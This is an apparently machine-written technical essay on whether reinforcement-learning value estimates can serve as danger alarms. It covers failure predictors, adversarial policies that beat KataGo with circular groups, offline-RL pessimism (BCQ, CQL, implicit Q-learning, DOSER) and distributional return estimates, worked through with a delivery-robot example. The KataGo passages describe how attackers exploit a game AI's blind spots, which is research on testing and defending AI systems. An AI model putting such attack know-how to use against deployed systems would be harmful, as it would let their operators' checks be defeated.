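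They also tried replaying catastrophic states to ordinary DQN more often, which did not help. This suggests that replaying the catastrophe itself is not enough, and that labelling the steps before it as dangerous is an important part of the method.

Training on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states inflates the fear model's output. Suppose that 1 state in 1,000 is dangerous in ordinary operation and the model outputs 0.9. That output means odds of 9 to 1 when half the states are dangerous. In ordinary operation, safe states outnumber dangerous ones 999 to 1, so the odds are 9 to 999 and the probability of danger is about 0.9%. Anyone using the output as an alarm would have to correct for this. Lipton and colleagues measured how often the agents died and how much they scored, but not how many deaths the model would have flagged or how often it would have been wrong.

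The method also requires a catastrophe to happen at least once and a person or program to recognise it afterwards. It protects against forgetting but has no examples of dangers the agent has never met.

### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues offer the best evidence that a danger estimate can work even when the agent almost never fails. They trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting situation, using data from earlier versions of the agent, which failed far more often. The network also received information about the version that produced each example, such as how long it had trained and how random its actions were. This predictor is a value function because it estimates the undiscounted return of an imaginary opponent that earns 1 whenever the agent fails.

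They tested it on the humanoid, whose starting situation was a standing pose, and on a simulated car, whose starting situation was the shape of the track and which failed if it hit a wall. They drew a set of ordinary starting situations, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with a new set until the agent failed. The table gives the median number of episodes to the first failure, over five agents for each task.

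| Method | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting situations | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Situations that led to failures in training | No better than random | 10,000 |
| Highest predicted risk | 5 | 33 |

The median reduction was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Expected search time fell from 2.7 hours to 1.1 minutes for the car and from 77 hours to 6 minutes for the humanoid. However, training the predictors took another 5 minutes for the car and 70 minutes for the humanoid.

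The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related places. Uesato and colleagues explain this with a simplified case in which the probability of failure is a product:

probability of failure = g(situation) × h(agent)

Here g describes how difficult a situation is, and h describes how prone an agent is to failure. If the early agents fail 1,000 times as often as the final one, they provide 1,000 times as many examples to learn g from. The final agent fails too rarely for anyone to learn its h accurately, but an error in h multiplies every prediction by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. A predictor trained on weaker agents can therefore rank situations correctly even though it typically overestimates the final agent's risk.

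A search needs to find only one failure, so the predictor might have found one kind and missed the rest. Uesato and colleagues therefore also estimated how often the agents failed in ordinary operation. They tested risky-looking situations more often and reduced the weight of each failure there in proportion, which keeps the estimate correct on average. This method needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. If the predictor had badly underrated a common kind of failure, each such failure would have carried a huge weight and made the estimates erratic. The predictor therefore covered most of the ways in which these agents failed.

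The risk predictor would still have made a poor alarm. A first failure after 33 episodes means the humanoid fell in only about 3% of the episodes with the highest predicted risk, so about 97% of alarms on those episodes would have been false. For the car, about 80% would have been false. An operator who has to stop the robot at every alarm would probably find those rates intolerable, although they are excellent for a test engineer looking for failures.

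Uesato and colleagues drew all their test situations from the training distribution and acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures are nothing like those of weaker agents. The Go program KataGo failed in positions that its training had hardly covered.

### KataGo's confidence in lost positions

KataGo learns Go by playing against itself. Its network has a policy head, which suggests moves, and a value head, which estimates the probability of winning. Before each move, a search explores possible continuations and combines the network's estimates for them. The number of visits measures how much it searches.

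The circular groups of stones with which an opponent defeated KataGo seldom arise in these games. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says he thinks the network learned patterns from ordinary groups and wrongly extrapolates them to circular ones. An example of such a pattern involves eyes, which are empty points that a group encloses and the opponent cannot fill. A group with two eyes usually survives. An eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it, but some circular groups survive with two eyes that look false by this rule. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset makes similar extrapolation errors for actions that the data do not cover.

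Self-play does little to correct such errors, because both players use the same network. If the network wrongly rates a circular group as safe, neither player sees a reason to attack or defend it. Search can also keep misjudged positions out of the training data. *Search-contempt* (2025) gives an example from chess, in which the network rated a position at 0.004, about even on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), although its true value was about −0.82. Standard search did not visit this position, so ordinary self-play would not have corrected the rating. The paper proposes a form of search that steers games into such positions so that the network can learn from them.

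*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network but otherwise had to win by legal moves. Its training took 14% as much computation as KataGo's, and it learned to encircle and capture circular groups. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. The opponent otherwise played poorly, and even amateurs beat it.

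KataGo's value estimate gave almost no useful warning in these games. It typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then dropped sharply, often only one move before the capture. A Go expert examined 25 of the attacker's wins against KataGo with little search and 25 against KataGo with 10 million visits. On average, the last chance to save the game came 6.4 moves before the capture in the first set and 8.4 in the second. A drop in the estimate one move before the capture would therefore usually have come too late.

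In some games the estimate rose and fell sharply before settling on a loss. In one randomly chosen game, it changed abruptly several times between moves 248 and 272, during a fight in which the players could take turns capturing. An alarm triggered by sudden drops would probably have sounded, but each recovery would have made it look false. The attacker's estimates for the same games changed more slowly and were less confident.

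Another attack from the same work shows that the error came from a lack of suitable data, not a limit of the network. This attacker induced a KataGo without search to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. After its last move in each of 250 games, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of the games. The attacker, which had a similar network trained on games of this kind, predicted that it would win 98.6% of the time and won 98.8%.

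The researchers also compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, which determined whether a doomed group formed a complete loop. The best move and the fate of every group were the same in both positions, but many versions of KataGo rated the two very differently, which links the error closely to the loop.

### More search and more examples

With unlimited search, KataGo could play out every continuation and would not need a value estimate. The researchers tested how far realistic amounts of search help, using ten positions where KataGo had missed its last chance to win. With the original 1,600 search visits, it chose a wrong move in all ten. It found a correct move in two positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000.

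However, an attacker trained against KataGo with more search learned to set deeper traps. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Search can make an alarm go off earlier by as many moves as the search looks ahead, but the same network still estimates the value of the position at the end of each line.

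In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from circular positions, many of which Wu had selected by hand. By May 2023, the original attacker had lost all 50 test games against a retrained KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wu reports that, with this small addition to its training, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong.

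New attackers soon found others. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. One was nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. The other was a new Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's can. The table combines their results with those of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* and *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later work.

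| Program | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
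| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained, larger loops | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last of the nine attackers, trained further | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks except the "gift" relied on circular groups. People see the variations as minor and can defend against all of them about equally well, but training KataGo on some did not reliably protect it against others. The defences did increase the compute attacks needed and often made them less effective against deep search. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause than the type of network, because the vision transformer had the same weakness.

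In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer attributes the remaining errors to the number of possible cases. Circular groups differ in their size, their eyes, the number of free points around them and what lies inside them, and these features combine in a vast number of ways. Self-play explores the comparable variety of ordinary fights reasonably well, but what the network learns from them does not carry over well enough to circular groups.

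In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it would normally capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. According to the developer, the shape is fairly common in ordinary games and nearly always harmless. The network's predictions for these positions stay the same when the rule changes. A detector of unfamiliar positions might miss this danger, because only the combination of the shape, the order of moves and the rule is rare.

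KataGo's history also indirectly tests the assumption that weak and strong agents fail in related places. The circular attack worked against a version from about a quarter of the way through training but not against an earlier one, and an attack developed against the earlier version did not work well against later ones. The earlier version probably judged circular groups no better, but it made more defensive moves when it was far ahead, and these often happened to save the group. A failure predictor trained on its games would therefore have had few such losses to learn from.

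### What a hostile opponent shows about ordinary use

The attacker's 97% win rate does not measure how often KataGo fails in ordinary games. Go players had used the program since 2019, and the researchers knew of no earlier case in which anyone had exploited these weaknesses. Uesato and colleagues could calculate failure rates for ordinary operation because they knew how much more often they had tested each risky situation than it would normally arise. Nobody has the comparable figures needed to convert the attacker's win rate into an ordinary failure rate.

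The attack shows that value estimates can be accurate on average and still be very wrong in rare positions. Suppose that in 1 game out of 100,000, KataGo misjudges a circular group and estimates a 99% chance of winning from a lost position. Across all games, this adds only about 0.001 percentage points to the average error, which no ordinary calibration test would detect. An error this rare is negligible for someone who only reviews ordinary games with KataGo, but it matters to someone who relies on the estimate to warn of defeat.

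How often such positions occur also depends on who is playing. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the circular attack from game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo-based program on a public server, without help from a computer. An error that almost never affects ordinary games can become common once people know about it. This is less of a problem for a robot working alone, because it has no opponent looking for its weaknesses, but its own policy still tends to favour actions that its critic overrates.

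Game programs also make errors when no opponent has trained to exploit them. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested the self-play method that KataGo builds on in Connect Four and Chomp, two games small enough to solve exactly. The programs played strongly but did not consistently choose the moves that the exact solution requires, either in full games or in randomly sampled positions. Errors in their value estimates also influenced the search, which affected the data for later training.

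Wu found something similar when he used KataGo to study Go on a 9×9 board. KataGo kept changing its assessment of different lines and refuting its own moves. He trained a version for a few more months on only 9×9 positions, including many that it had misjudged. It became much better but still gave questionable estimates in many side variations. None of these examples involves the near-certainty that KataGo showed in its lost games. They suggest that value estimates are often unreliable away from the usual lines of play, and that a hostile opponent mainly helps find the worst cases.

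## Learning from a fixed dataset: extrapolation error and pessimism

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent entirely on existing records, such as hospital files or recordings of human driving. This suits fields where trial and error would be dangerous, but the agent cannot try an action during training to find out whether its value estimate is too high. The critic must still estimate the value of actions that nobody took in the records. Many of these are dangerous, because the people who produced the records usually avoided danger.

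### How an untried action raises other estimates

Suppose human drivers steered the delivery robot around a building for a month. At a junction near the stairwell they always took the corridor, and deliveries from there earned 12 on average. No driver used the shortcut along the top step.

The records contain many moves into the junction. Q-learning computes the training target for each one from the highest estimate among the actions available there. The critic has data for the corridor and estimates its value at 12. It has no data for the shortcut, but a neural network outputs a number anyway, extrapolated from similar inputs. If shorter routes earned more elsewhere in the building, that number might be 20. The target for the move into the junction is then 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 instead of 0.99 × 12 = 11.9. Further backups carry the error back along the route, and ten steps before the junction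 the estimate is 18.1 instead of 10.9. The policy learns to head for the junction and take the shortcut, and the records contain no attempts at the shortcut that could correct the estimate.

If the network's output for the shortcut had been 5, it would not have affected the maximum. Errors in the value estimates of untried actions therefore spread mostly when they are overestimates.

The error can also compound, because the network uses the same weights for tried and untried actions. Suppose its estimate for the shortcut is always 5% higher than its estimate for the move into the junction. With a discount of 0.99, each round of training sets the move's estimate to 0.99 times the shortcut's, and the shortcut's estimate then rises to 1.05 times the result. Each round therefore multiplies the estimates by about 1.04, so an estimate of 20 grows to about 960 after 100 rounds. With a discount of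 0.9, the multiplier is 0.945 and the error shrinks toward zero.

### Two agents with the same data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and traced it to three sources. The data may contain nothing close to the action the new policy would choose. The data may also contain too few outcomes of an action to show how likely each one is. Finally, because training minimises the average error over the data, an action that is rare in the data gets little weight even if the new policy would take it often.

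They demonstrated the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with the actor-critic method DDPG. In each of three experiments, one agent collected the data and another learned from them without ever acting:

- The second agent learned from everything the first had stored over a million steps of training, with a lot of random noise in its actions for variety.
- Both agents trained at the same time on the same stored experience, but only the first one acted.
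- The second agent learned from a million steps by a fully trained expert.

The second agent did much worse than the first in all three experiments, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The simultaneous-training experiment is the most informative because both agents had the same algorithm and the same data. The first agent's estimates stayed stable because it kept trying the actions to which its critic gave high values. In the expert experiment, the second agent soon began choosing actions whose values its critic overestimated instead of the expert's actions. Its value estimate rose sharply while the robot failed to learn to hop.

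Results on Atari games were similar. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) trained several methods on data from a single policy per game, and the existing methods did worse than the policy that had collected the data. The methods that performed best also had stable value estimates.

Extrapolation error can grow quickly with the time horizon. *Frictional Q-Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the known upper bound on this error is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)². Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound a hundred times larger, though typical errors may be far below it.

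Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), keeps the agent's actions close to those in the data. A generative network learns which actions are typical in each state and proposes several candidates. A second network adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest value estimate. The training target gives extra weight to the lower of two critics' estimates, which penalises unfamiliar future states. In every task, BCQ matched or beat the policy that had collected the data, and its value estimates were stable.

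Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that, in a finite environment without randomness, a policy has no extrapolation error if it takes only recorded actions in recorded states, even when each step is recorded only once. But if outcomes are random, an exact value may require infinitely many records.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Another approach lets the critic consider every action but lowers its estimates where data are scarce. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analysed this form of pessimism. Without it, a rarely tried action can easily come out on top by luck, because its estimate is noisier. Their method subtracts a penalty Γ from each target:

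pessimistic Q(s, a) = estimated target(s, a) − Γ(s, a)

With a chosen high probability, the penalty Γ must be at least as large as the error in the estimated target for all states and actions at once. When states and actions are stored in a table, the paper's formula sets Γ for each state and action to a constant divided by √(N + 1), where N is how many times the data contain that action in that state.

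Now suppose the drivers did take the shortcut 4 times, against 400 times for the corridor. All four shortcut trips went well, and each earned 20. The robot falls on one shortcut trip in five, so the shortcut's true value is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4. The probability of four good trips in a row is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Ordinary Q-learning picks the shortcut. With a penalty of 50/√N, the corridor drops from 12 to 9.5 and the shortcut from 20 to −5, so the agent takes the corridor.

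Jin and colleagues proved that the policy learned this way falls short of the best possible policy by at most

2 × (expected sum of Γ along the best policy's path)

The argument is short when there is only one decision. The agent takes the action with the highest pessimistic value, and that action's true value is at least as high as its pessimistic value. The best action's pessimistic value is at most two penalties below its true value, because the estimate may be too low by one penalty and the agent then subtracts another. The chosen action's true value is therefore at least the best action's true value minus two penalties. In the example, this guarantees a return of at least 12 − 2 × 2.5 = 7, and the agent actually gets 12.

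This guarantee concerns the quality of the agent's decisions. It depends only on how well the data cover the best policy's path, so the estimates for other actions can be far too low without weakening it. If the shortcut were perfectly safe, it would be the best action, with a true value of 20. The guarantee would be 20 − 2 × 25 = −30, which is useless, and the agent would lose 8 by taking the corridor.

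Jin and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1 and raise any negative estimate to 0. An untried action can therefore get the same value as one that is certain to earn nothing.

The penalty requires a measure of uncertainty, which for neural networks is usually the disagreement among an ensemble. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, average two critics' estimates and subtract half the difference between them, which gives the lower of the two.

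### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoided measuring uncertainty. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the critic's training loss that lowers its estimates for actions the agent might choose and raises them for actions in the data:

loss = α × (average Q of actions drawn from μ − average Q of recorded actions) + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

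Here α sets the strength of the pessimism, and μ is a distribution over actions, such as the agent's current policy. For a table of values, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α × (μ(a) / share(a) − 1)

where share(a) is the fraction of recorded visits to the state in which the driver took action a. An action that the agent favours more than the drivers did gets a lower estimate, and one that it favours less gets a higher one.

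The table shows the results of this formula for the junction with α = 0.5. In one row, μ gives both actions equal weight. In the other, μ weights each action in proportion to e^Q, so actions with higher estimates get more weight. Kumar and colleagues mainly tested this second version.

| | Corridor, 400 tries | Shortcut, 4 tries |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 12 | −4 |
| Average in the records | 12 | 20 |
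| After subtracting 50/√N | 9.5 | −5 |
| CQL, equal weights | 12.25 | −4.75 |
| CQL, more weight on higher estimates | 12.1 | 10.7 |

With all three forms of pessimism, the corridor has the highest estimated value. The usual version of CQL still gives the dangerous shortcut a value of 10.7. As the shortcut's estimate falls, μ gives it less weight and the downward push weakens, so the estimate settles just below the corridor's. The agent therefore chooses the corridor, but an alarm triggered by negative values would not go off.

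Kumar and colleagues proved that, if α is large enough, then at every state in the dataset the estimated value, averaged over the policy's actions, is no higher than the true value. The estimate for a single action can still be too high. In the row with equal weights, the corridor's estimate is above its true value, but the average of the two estimates is 3.75, just below the true average of 4. A simpler version of the loss, without the term that raises the estimates of recorded actions, gives a lower bound for each action, but its estimates are much lower.

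They also compared predicted values with the returns the trained agents obtained on Hopper. The table shows the predicted value minus the true one, averaged over states in the dataset. BEAR, like BCQ, keeps the policy close to the data.

| Source of the data | CQL | CQL, simpler version | BEAR | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre policy | −7 | −157 | 4 | 885,000 |
| Stored experience from training | −11 | −23 | 1,399 | 2,470 |
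| Mediocre and expert policies | −43 | −151 | 66 | 24,050 |

With only two critics, the overestimates ranged from millions to trillions. CQL was the only method whose estimates were too low on all three datasets, and its usual version came closer to the true values than its other version. This is strong evidence that CQL prevents runaway estimates. But the results are again averages, so we can learn little from them about the rare states just before a fall.

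### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning avoids untried actions during value training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) trains a separate estimate V of each state's value, using only the Q estimates of recorded actions. The squared error has weight τ when V is below a Q estimate and weight 1 − τ when V is above it. At τ = 0.5, V becomes the ordinary average of the recorded actions' estimates. A higher τ raises V, and *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) notes that V approaches the maximum of these estimates as τ approaches 1. The critic then uses r + γ·V(s′) as its target, so it never needs a value for an action missing from the data.

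At the junction, 400 recorded actions have an estimate of 12, and the 4 from lucky trips have an estimate of 20. With τ = 0.9, the lucky trips raise V only slightly, to 12.7, whereas ordinary Q-learning would use 20.

A low V from this method is fairly strong evidence of danger in a state that people visited often, because it means that even the better actions they tried there turned out badly. Such a state is close to a dead-end, although an untried action might still help. The method also separates skill from luck, because it averages over the random outcomes of each action before favouring the better actions. The wet floor, where every route is equally slippery, therefore gets the correct value of 14 if the data are plentiful.

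### Bad or merely unknown

A pessimistic value combines an estimate of the return with a measure of how well the data support it. It can be low because the estimated return is low or because the data support is weak. The table shows three possible shortcuts, each with a penalty of 50/√N.

| Shortcut | Tries | Falls | Average in the records | Pessimistic value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
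| Dangerous and well known | 400 | 75 | −2.5 | −5 | −2.5 |
| Dangerous and little known | 4 | 0 | 20 | −5 | −4 |
| Safe and little known | 4 | 0 | 20 | −5 | 20 |

All three have the same pessimistic value. This hardly matters for choosing a route, since the robot has a corridor worth 12. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value might be high. But an overseer should respond differently in each case. A shortcut with 75 recorded falls should be closed, while one with four good trips needs a careful test.

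A monitor could store the average and the penalty separately. The well-known shortcut would have an average of −2.5 and a penalty of 2.5, and the other two would each have an average of 20 and a penalty of 25. This separates known danger from ignorance, but only more data can tell the two little-known shortcuts apart. For longer routes, the monitor would need to add up rewards and penalties separately. This is harder with CQL, because training builds the penalty into the critic's weights.

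CQL lowers its value estimates when the agent acts differently from the drivers. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that, without approximation error, the gap between the estimated and true values depends on the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the agent acts exactly as the drivers did, the gap is zero. If in one state it always takes an action that they took 1% of the time, that state adds 99α to the gap. Later states where the two differ add to it too, after discounting. A sudden drop in a CQL value can therefore mean that the agent is about to do something unusual, whether or not it is dangerous.

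This could help an overseer who wants to know about any departure from normal practice. It is likely to give many false alarms if used to detect danger, because harmless unfamiliar steps can easily outnumber dangerous ones.

It also matters whether the alarm monitors the value of the state or of the action. The junction's pessimistic value is 9.5 because the agent can take the corridor, and it stays at 9.5 however low the shortcut's value is. If a person or a software fault steers the robot onto the shortcut, an alarm on the junction's value will therefore not go off, though one on the value of the action taken would.

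### States that appear nowhere in the records

CQL lowers the value estimates of unfamiliar actions only in states from the dataset. Kumar and colleagues chose this because the training targets never involve other states. The proven lower bounds hold only for states in the dataset, and Kumar and colleagues warn that the agent may meet different ones once it starts to act.

Suppose a passer-by knocks the robot onto a ledge that no driver visited. CQL has never lowered the value of any action there, so the network's estimates are again extrapolations. They may be low if the ledge resembles places with many falls, or high if it resembles a short route to the delivery point. No choice of α guarantees that they are low. The critic's estimates may therefore be pessimistic for an unfamiliar move at the junction but optimistic for the unfamiliar place it leads to.

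Neither BCQ nor implicit Q-learning covers new states such as the ledge. BCQ's generative network must extrapolate which actions are typical there, and implicit Q-learning has no recorded actions from that state to learn from. Jin and colleagues' penalty does cover new states, because it must be large enough for every state and action. In practice, this requires an uncertainty measure that rises in unfamiliar states, which a neural network does not automatically provide.

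A designer could combine a pessimistic value estimate with a separate detector of unfamiliar states. The value estimate would then serve as an alarm only where the data support it, and elsewhere the detector would flag the state as unfamiliar.

### Pessimism that varies with the state

A fixed level of pessimism can be too weak where data are scarce and too strong where they are plentiful. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) adapts implicit Q-learning to adjust the level for each state. It trains several value networks and measures how much they disagree. It also computes the difference between each state's value and its target, r + γ·V(s′), on a held-out fifth of the data, and uses conformal prediction to take a high quantile of these differences. It divides the disagreement by this quantile and, if the ratio is high, lowers τ to make the value estimate more cautious. It also subtracts a constant κ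 times the disagreement from the training targets.

The method does not guarantee a limited rate of missed dangers, even though it uses conformal prediction. Upadhyay describes dividing by the quantile as a global rescaling that makes disagreement comparable between tasks, not as a guarantee for each state. The conformal bound applies to the differences on new data from the same source, but the trained agent may visit other states. Small differences also do not prove that the values are right, because the junction and the state before it agree perfectly if both have the shortcut's inflated value. Early in training, when the networks fit the data poorly, the quantile is large, so dividing by it makes the disagreement look small in most states.

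UNIQ averaged 85.2 over nine simulated robot tasks, compared with 81.6 for implicit Q-learning, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. Its tests also show that the strength of the penalty, κ, is hard to choose. Raising κ from 0 to 1 improved the score on one Hopper dataset from 45.4 to 54.9, but cut it from 58.1 to 13.7 on another, which contained experience stored during training. Each figure comes from a single training run, so only the large differences are strong evidence. They suggest that an alarm based on pessimistic values will need to be retuned for a new task.

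Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, tried to sort unfamiliar actions into beneficial and detrimental ones. Their method, DOSER, trains two diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. One learns the typical actions in each state, and the other learns the typical states. To test an action, DOSER adds noise to it and uses the first model to restore it. A large error means the action is unlike those in the dataset. A third model then predicts the state that the unfamiliar action leads to. DOSER calls the action beneficial if that state is familiar and its value is at least as high as that of the state the best familiar action leads to. It calls all other unfamiliar actions detrimental.

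DOSER labels some actions as detrimental and trains the critic to push their value estimates towards the lowest possible value, which is the lowest reward divided by 1 − γ. With a lowest reward of −1 and a discount γ of 0.99, that is −100. Low estimates for these actions are therefore not independent evidence that the critic has recognised danger. The label also covers harmless actions that lead to new states.

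Mistaking a dangerous step for a beneficial one is more worrying. The model that predicts the next state learns from the same records as the critic. If those records contain no falls, the model may predict that a step over the edge leads to more floor. DOSER would then class the step as beneficial and raise its value. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on this model's accuracy.

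DOSER's state values can also hide risk. Unlike implicit Q-learning, DOSER fits V directly to individual recorded outcomes and gives extra weight to the good ones, so it does not distinguish good luck from good actions. If 1 crossing in 20 of the wet floor ends in a fall, then with τ = 0.9 the wet floor would get a value of 19.3 instead of 14.

DOSER averaged 93.2 on the same kind of robot tasks. A version that penalised all unfamiliar actions equally averaged 91.6, and one that sorted them into beneficial and detrimental but gave the beneficial ones no bonus averaged 92.1. Sorting alone added only half a point. These scores measure the agent's performance, not how many of the actions labelled detrimental would have caused harm.

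### The cost of too much pessimism

Excessive pessimism can be dangerous, because the right response to an emergency is often rare in the data. Suppose a trolley rolls towards the delivery robot. In 400 recorded cases the driver stopped and was hit, with an average return of −10. In one case the driver reversed out of the way, with a return of 15. With a penalty of 50/√N, the estimated value is −12.5 for stopping and −35 for reversing, so the robot stops and the trolley hits it. An alarm based on these values would correctly go off, but it would also make it look as if the robot had no good option.

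Too much pessimism can also lower performance on ordinary tasks. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* mixed expert data with random actions for two simulated robots and found that CQL did worse as the share of random data grew. CQL penalises an agent for choosing actions that are rare in the data, and adding random data makes the expert's actions rarer. Yet random data could also help a critic learn to recognise danger, because they show the consequences of many actions, including failures.

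In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) argue that methods like CQL are often overly pessimistic and that CQL's performance depends heavily on the choice of α. Their method computes its targets from several consecutive recorded steps instead of one. The targets then rely less on estimates for untried actions, so a mild penalty is enough. Without that penalty, the estimates approach the value of a mixed policy, which acts like the drivers with probability λ and like the agent otherwise. This makes the estimates more stable but less suitable for monitoring the agent, because they will be too high for the agent if it is reckless and the drivers were careful.

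## Learning the whole distribution of returns

Pessimism lowers value estimates where data are scarce. But even with unlimited data, a correct average can hide danger, as it did on the wet floor. Suppose one of the delivery robot's routes earns 10 on 98% of trips and loses 100 on the other 2%. Its mean return is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8, the same as a route that earns 7.8 every time. Distributional reinforcement learning trains the critic to predict how likely each return is, so an overseer can look at the bad outcomes separately.

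### Predicting a distribution

The ordinary Bellman equation relates the average returns of successive states. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, built an Atari-playing agent on a version that relates the random returns themselves:

Z(s, a) = R + γ·Z(s′, a′)

Here Z(s, a) is the random return after action a in state s, R is the reward, and the equals sign means both sides have the same probability distribution. Suppose the robot is one step away from the risky route, the step gives no reward, and the discount is 0.9. Its return is then 9 with probability 98% and −90 with probability 2%. If the step could lead to several states, the backup mixes their return distributions, weighting each by the probability of reaching that state.

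Bellemare and colleagues proved that repeated backups converge on the true distribution if the policy is fixed, but only the mean is sure to converge while the agent is still improving its policy. Suppose one action always earns 0 and another earns 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 0, so the agent may keep switching between them, which moves the predicted worst case between 0 and −1. An alarm based on the distribution is therefore more dependable once the policy has stopped changing.

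Their agent, C51, assigns a probability to each of 51 fixed returns. After a backup, most returns fall between these points, so the algorithm splits their probability between the two nearest points, which blurs the predictions. The Atari games were deterministic, yet the predicted distributions were often close to bell curves. Bellemare and colleagues think the blurring caused this. Some of the risk such a critic predicts may therefore not exist.

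The fixed points can also understate a large loss. For Atari, they ran from −10 to 10, and the algorithm moved any return outside that range to the nearest end. With the same range, the robot's loss of 100 would count as a loss of 10, and the risky route's mean would be 9.6.

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, removed the fixed range. Their network outputs N returns, each of which represents an equal share of the outcomes. Output number i estimates the quantile at level τ = (2i − 1)/(2N), which is the return that separates the lowest fraction τ of outcomes from the rest. If u is an observed return minus the estimate, the quantile loss is

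τ·u if u is positive, and (1 − τ)·|u| if u is negative

At τ = 0.01, a return below the estimate pulls it down 99 times as hard as a return above pulls it up. On the risky route, the total pull is 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0198 downwards and 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 upwards, so the estimate falls to −100. At τ = 0.05, the pull is 0.019 downwards and 0.049 upwards, so the estimate settles at 10.

A critic with too few quantiles therefore misses rare disasters. With 20 quantiles, the lowest level is 0.025, and all 20 estimates settle at 10. With 50, the lowest level is 0.01, and one of them correctly falls to −100.

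An example from Space Invaders suggests that these predictions can contain useful warnings. In one position, three of the available actions fired the laser too early, which eventually lost the game. For these actions, C51 gave a substantial probability to a return of 0, clearly separate from the higher returns for surviving. But one example does not show how often such predictions come true. C51 outscored DQN in 50 of 57 games, but these scores do not show this either, because C51 chose its actions by their mean predicted return.

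### The average of the worst outcomes

The usual summary of the bad outcomes is CVaR. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the average of all quantiles from level 0 up to a chosen level α:

CVaR = (1/α) × ∫ (quantile at level τ) dτ, from τ = 0 to τ = α

With α = 5%, the worst 5% of trips on the risky route are the 2% that lose 100 and another 3% that earn 10. The route's CVaR is therefore (0.02 × (−100) + 0.03 × 10)/0.05 = −34. The steady route has a CVaR of 7.8, so an alarm with a threshold of 0 would flag only the risky route.

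A simpler definition, the average of all returns at or below the 5% quantile, works only for continuous distributions. On the risky route, the 5% quantile is 10 and no return is higher, so the simpler definition averages every return and gives 7.8.

Rigter and colleagues also describe CVaR as the mean return after an adversary has changed the probabilities, without making any outcome more than 1/α times as likely. For α = 5% the limit is 20 times, so the adversary raises the chance of disaster from 2% to 40%, and the mean becomes 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × 10 = −34. But if the critic gives a disaster a probability of zero, multiplying it still gives zero, so a smaller α does not help.

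A critic can easily make this mistake. The table shows what it would learn about the risky route from 100 trips if it recorded how often each return occurred.

| Disasters in 100 trips | Probability | Estimated mean | Estimated 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 27% | 8.9 | −12 |
| 2 | 27% | 7.8 | −34 |
| 3 | 18% | 6.7 | −56 |
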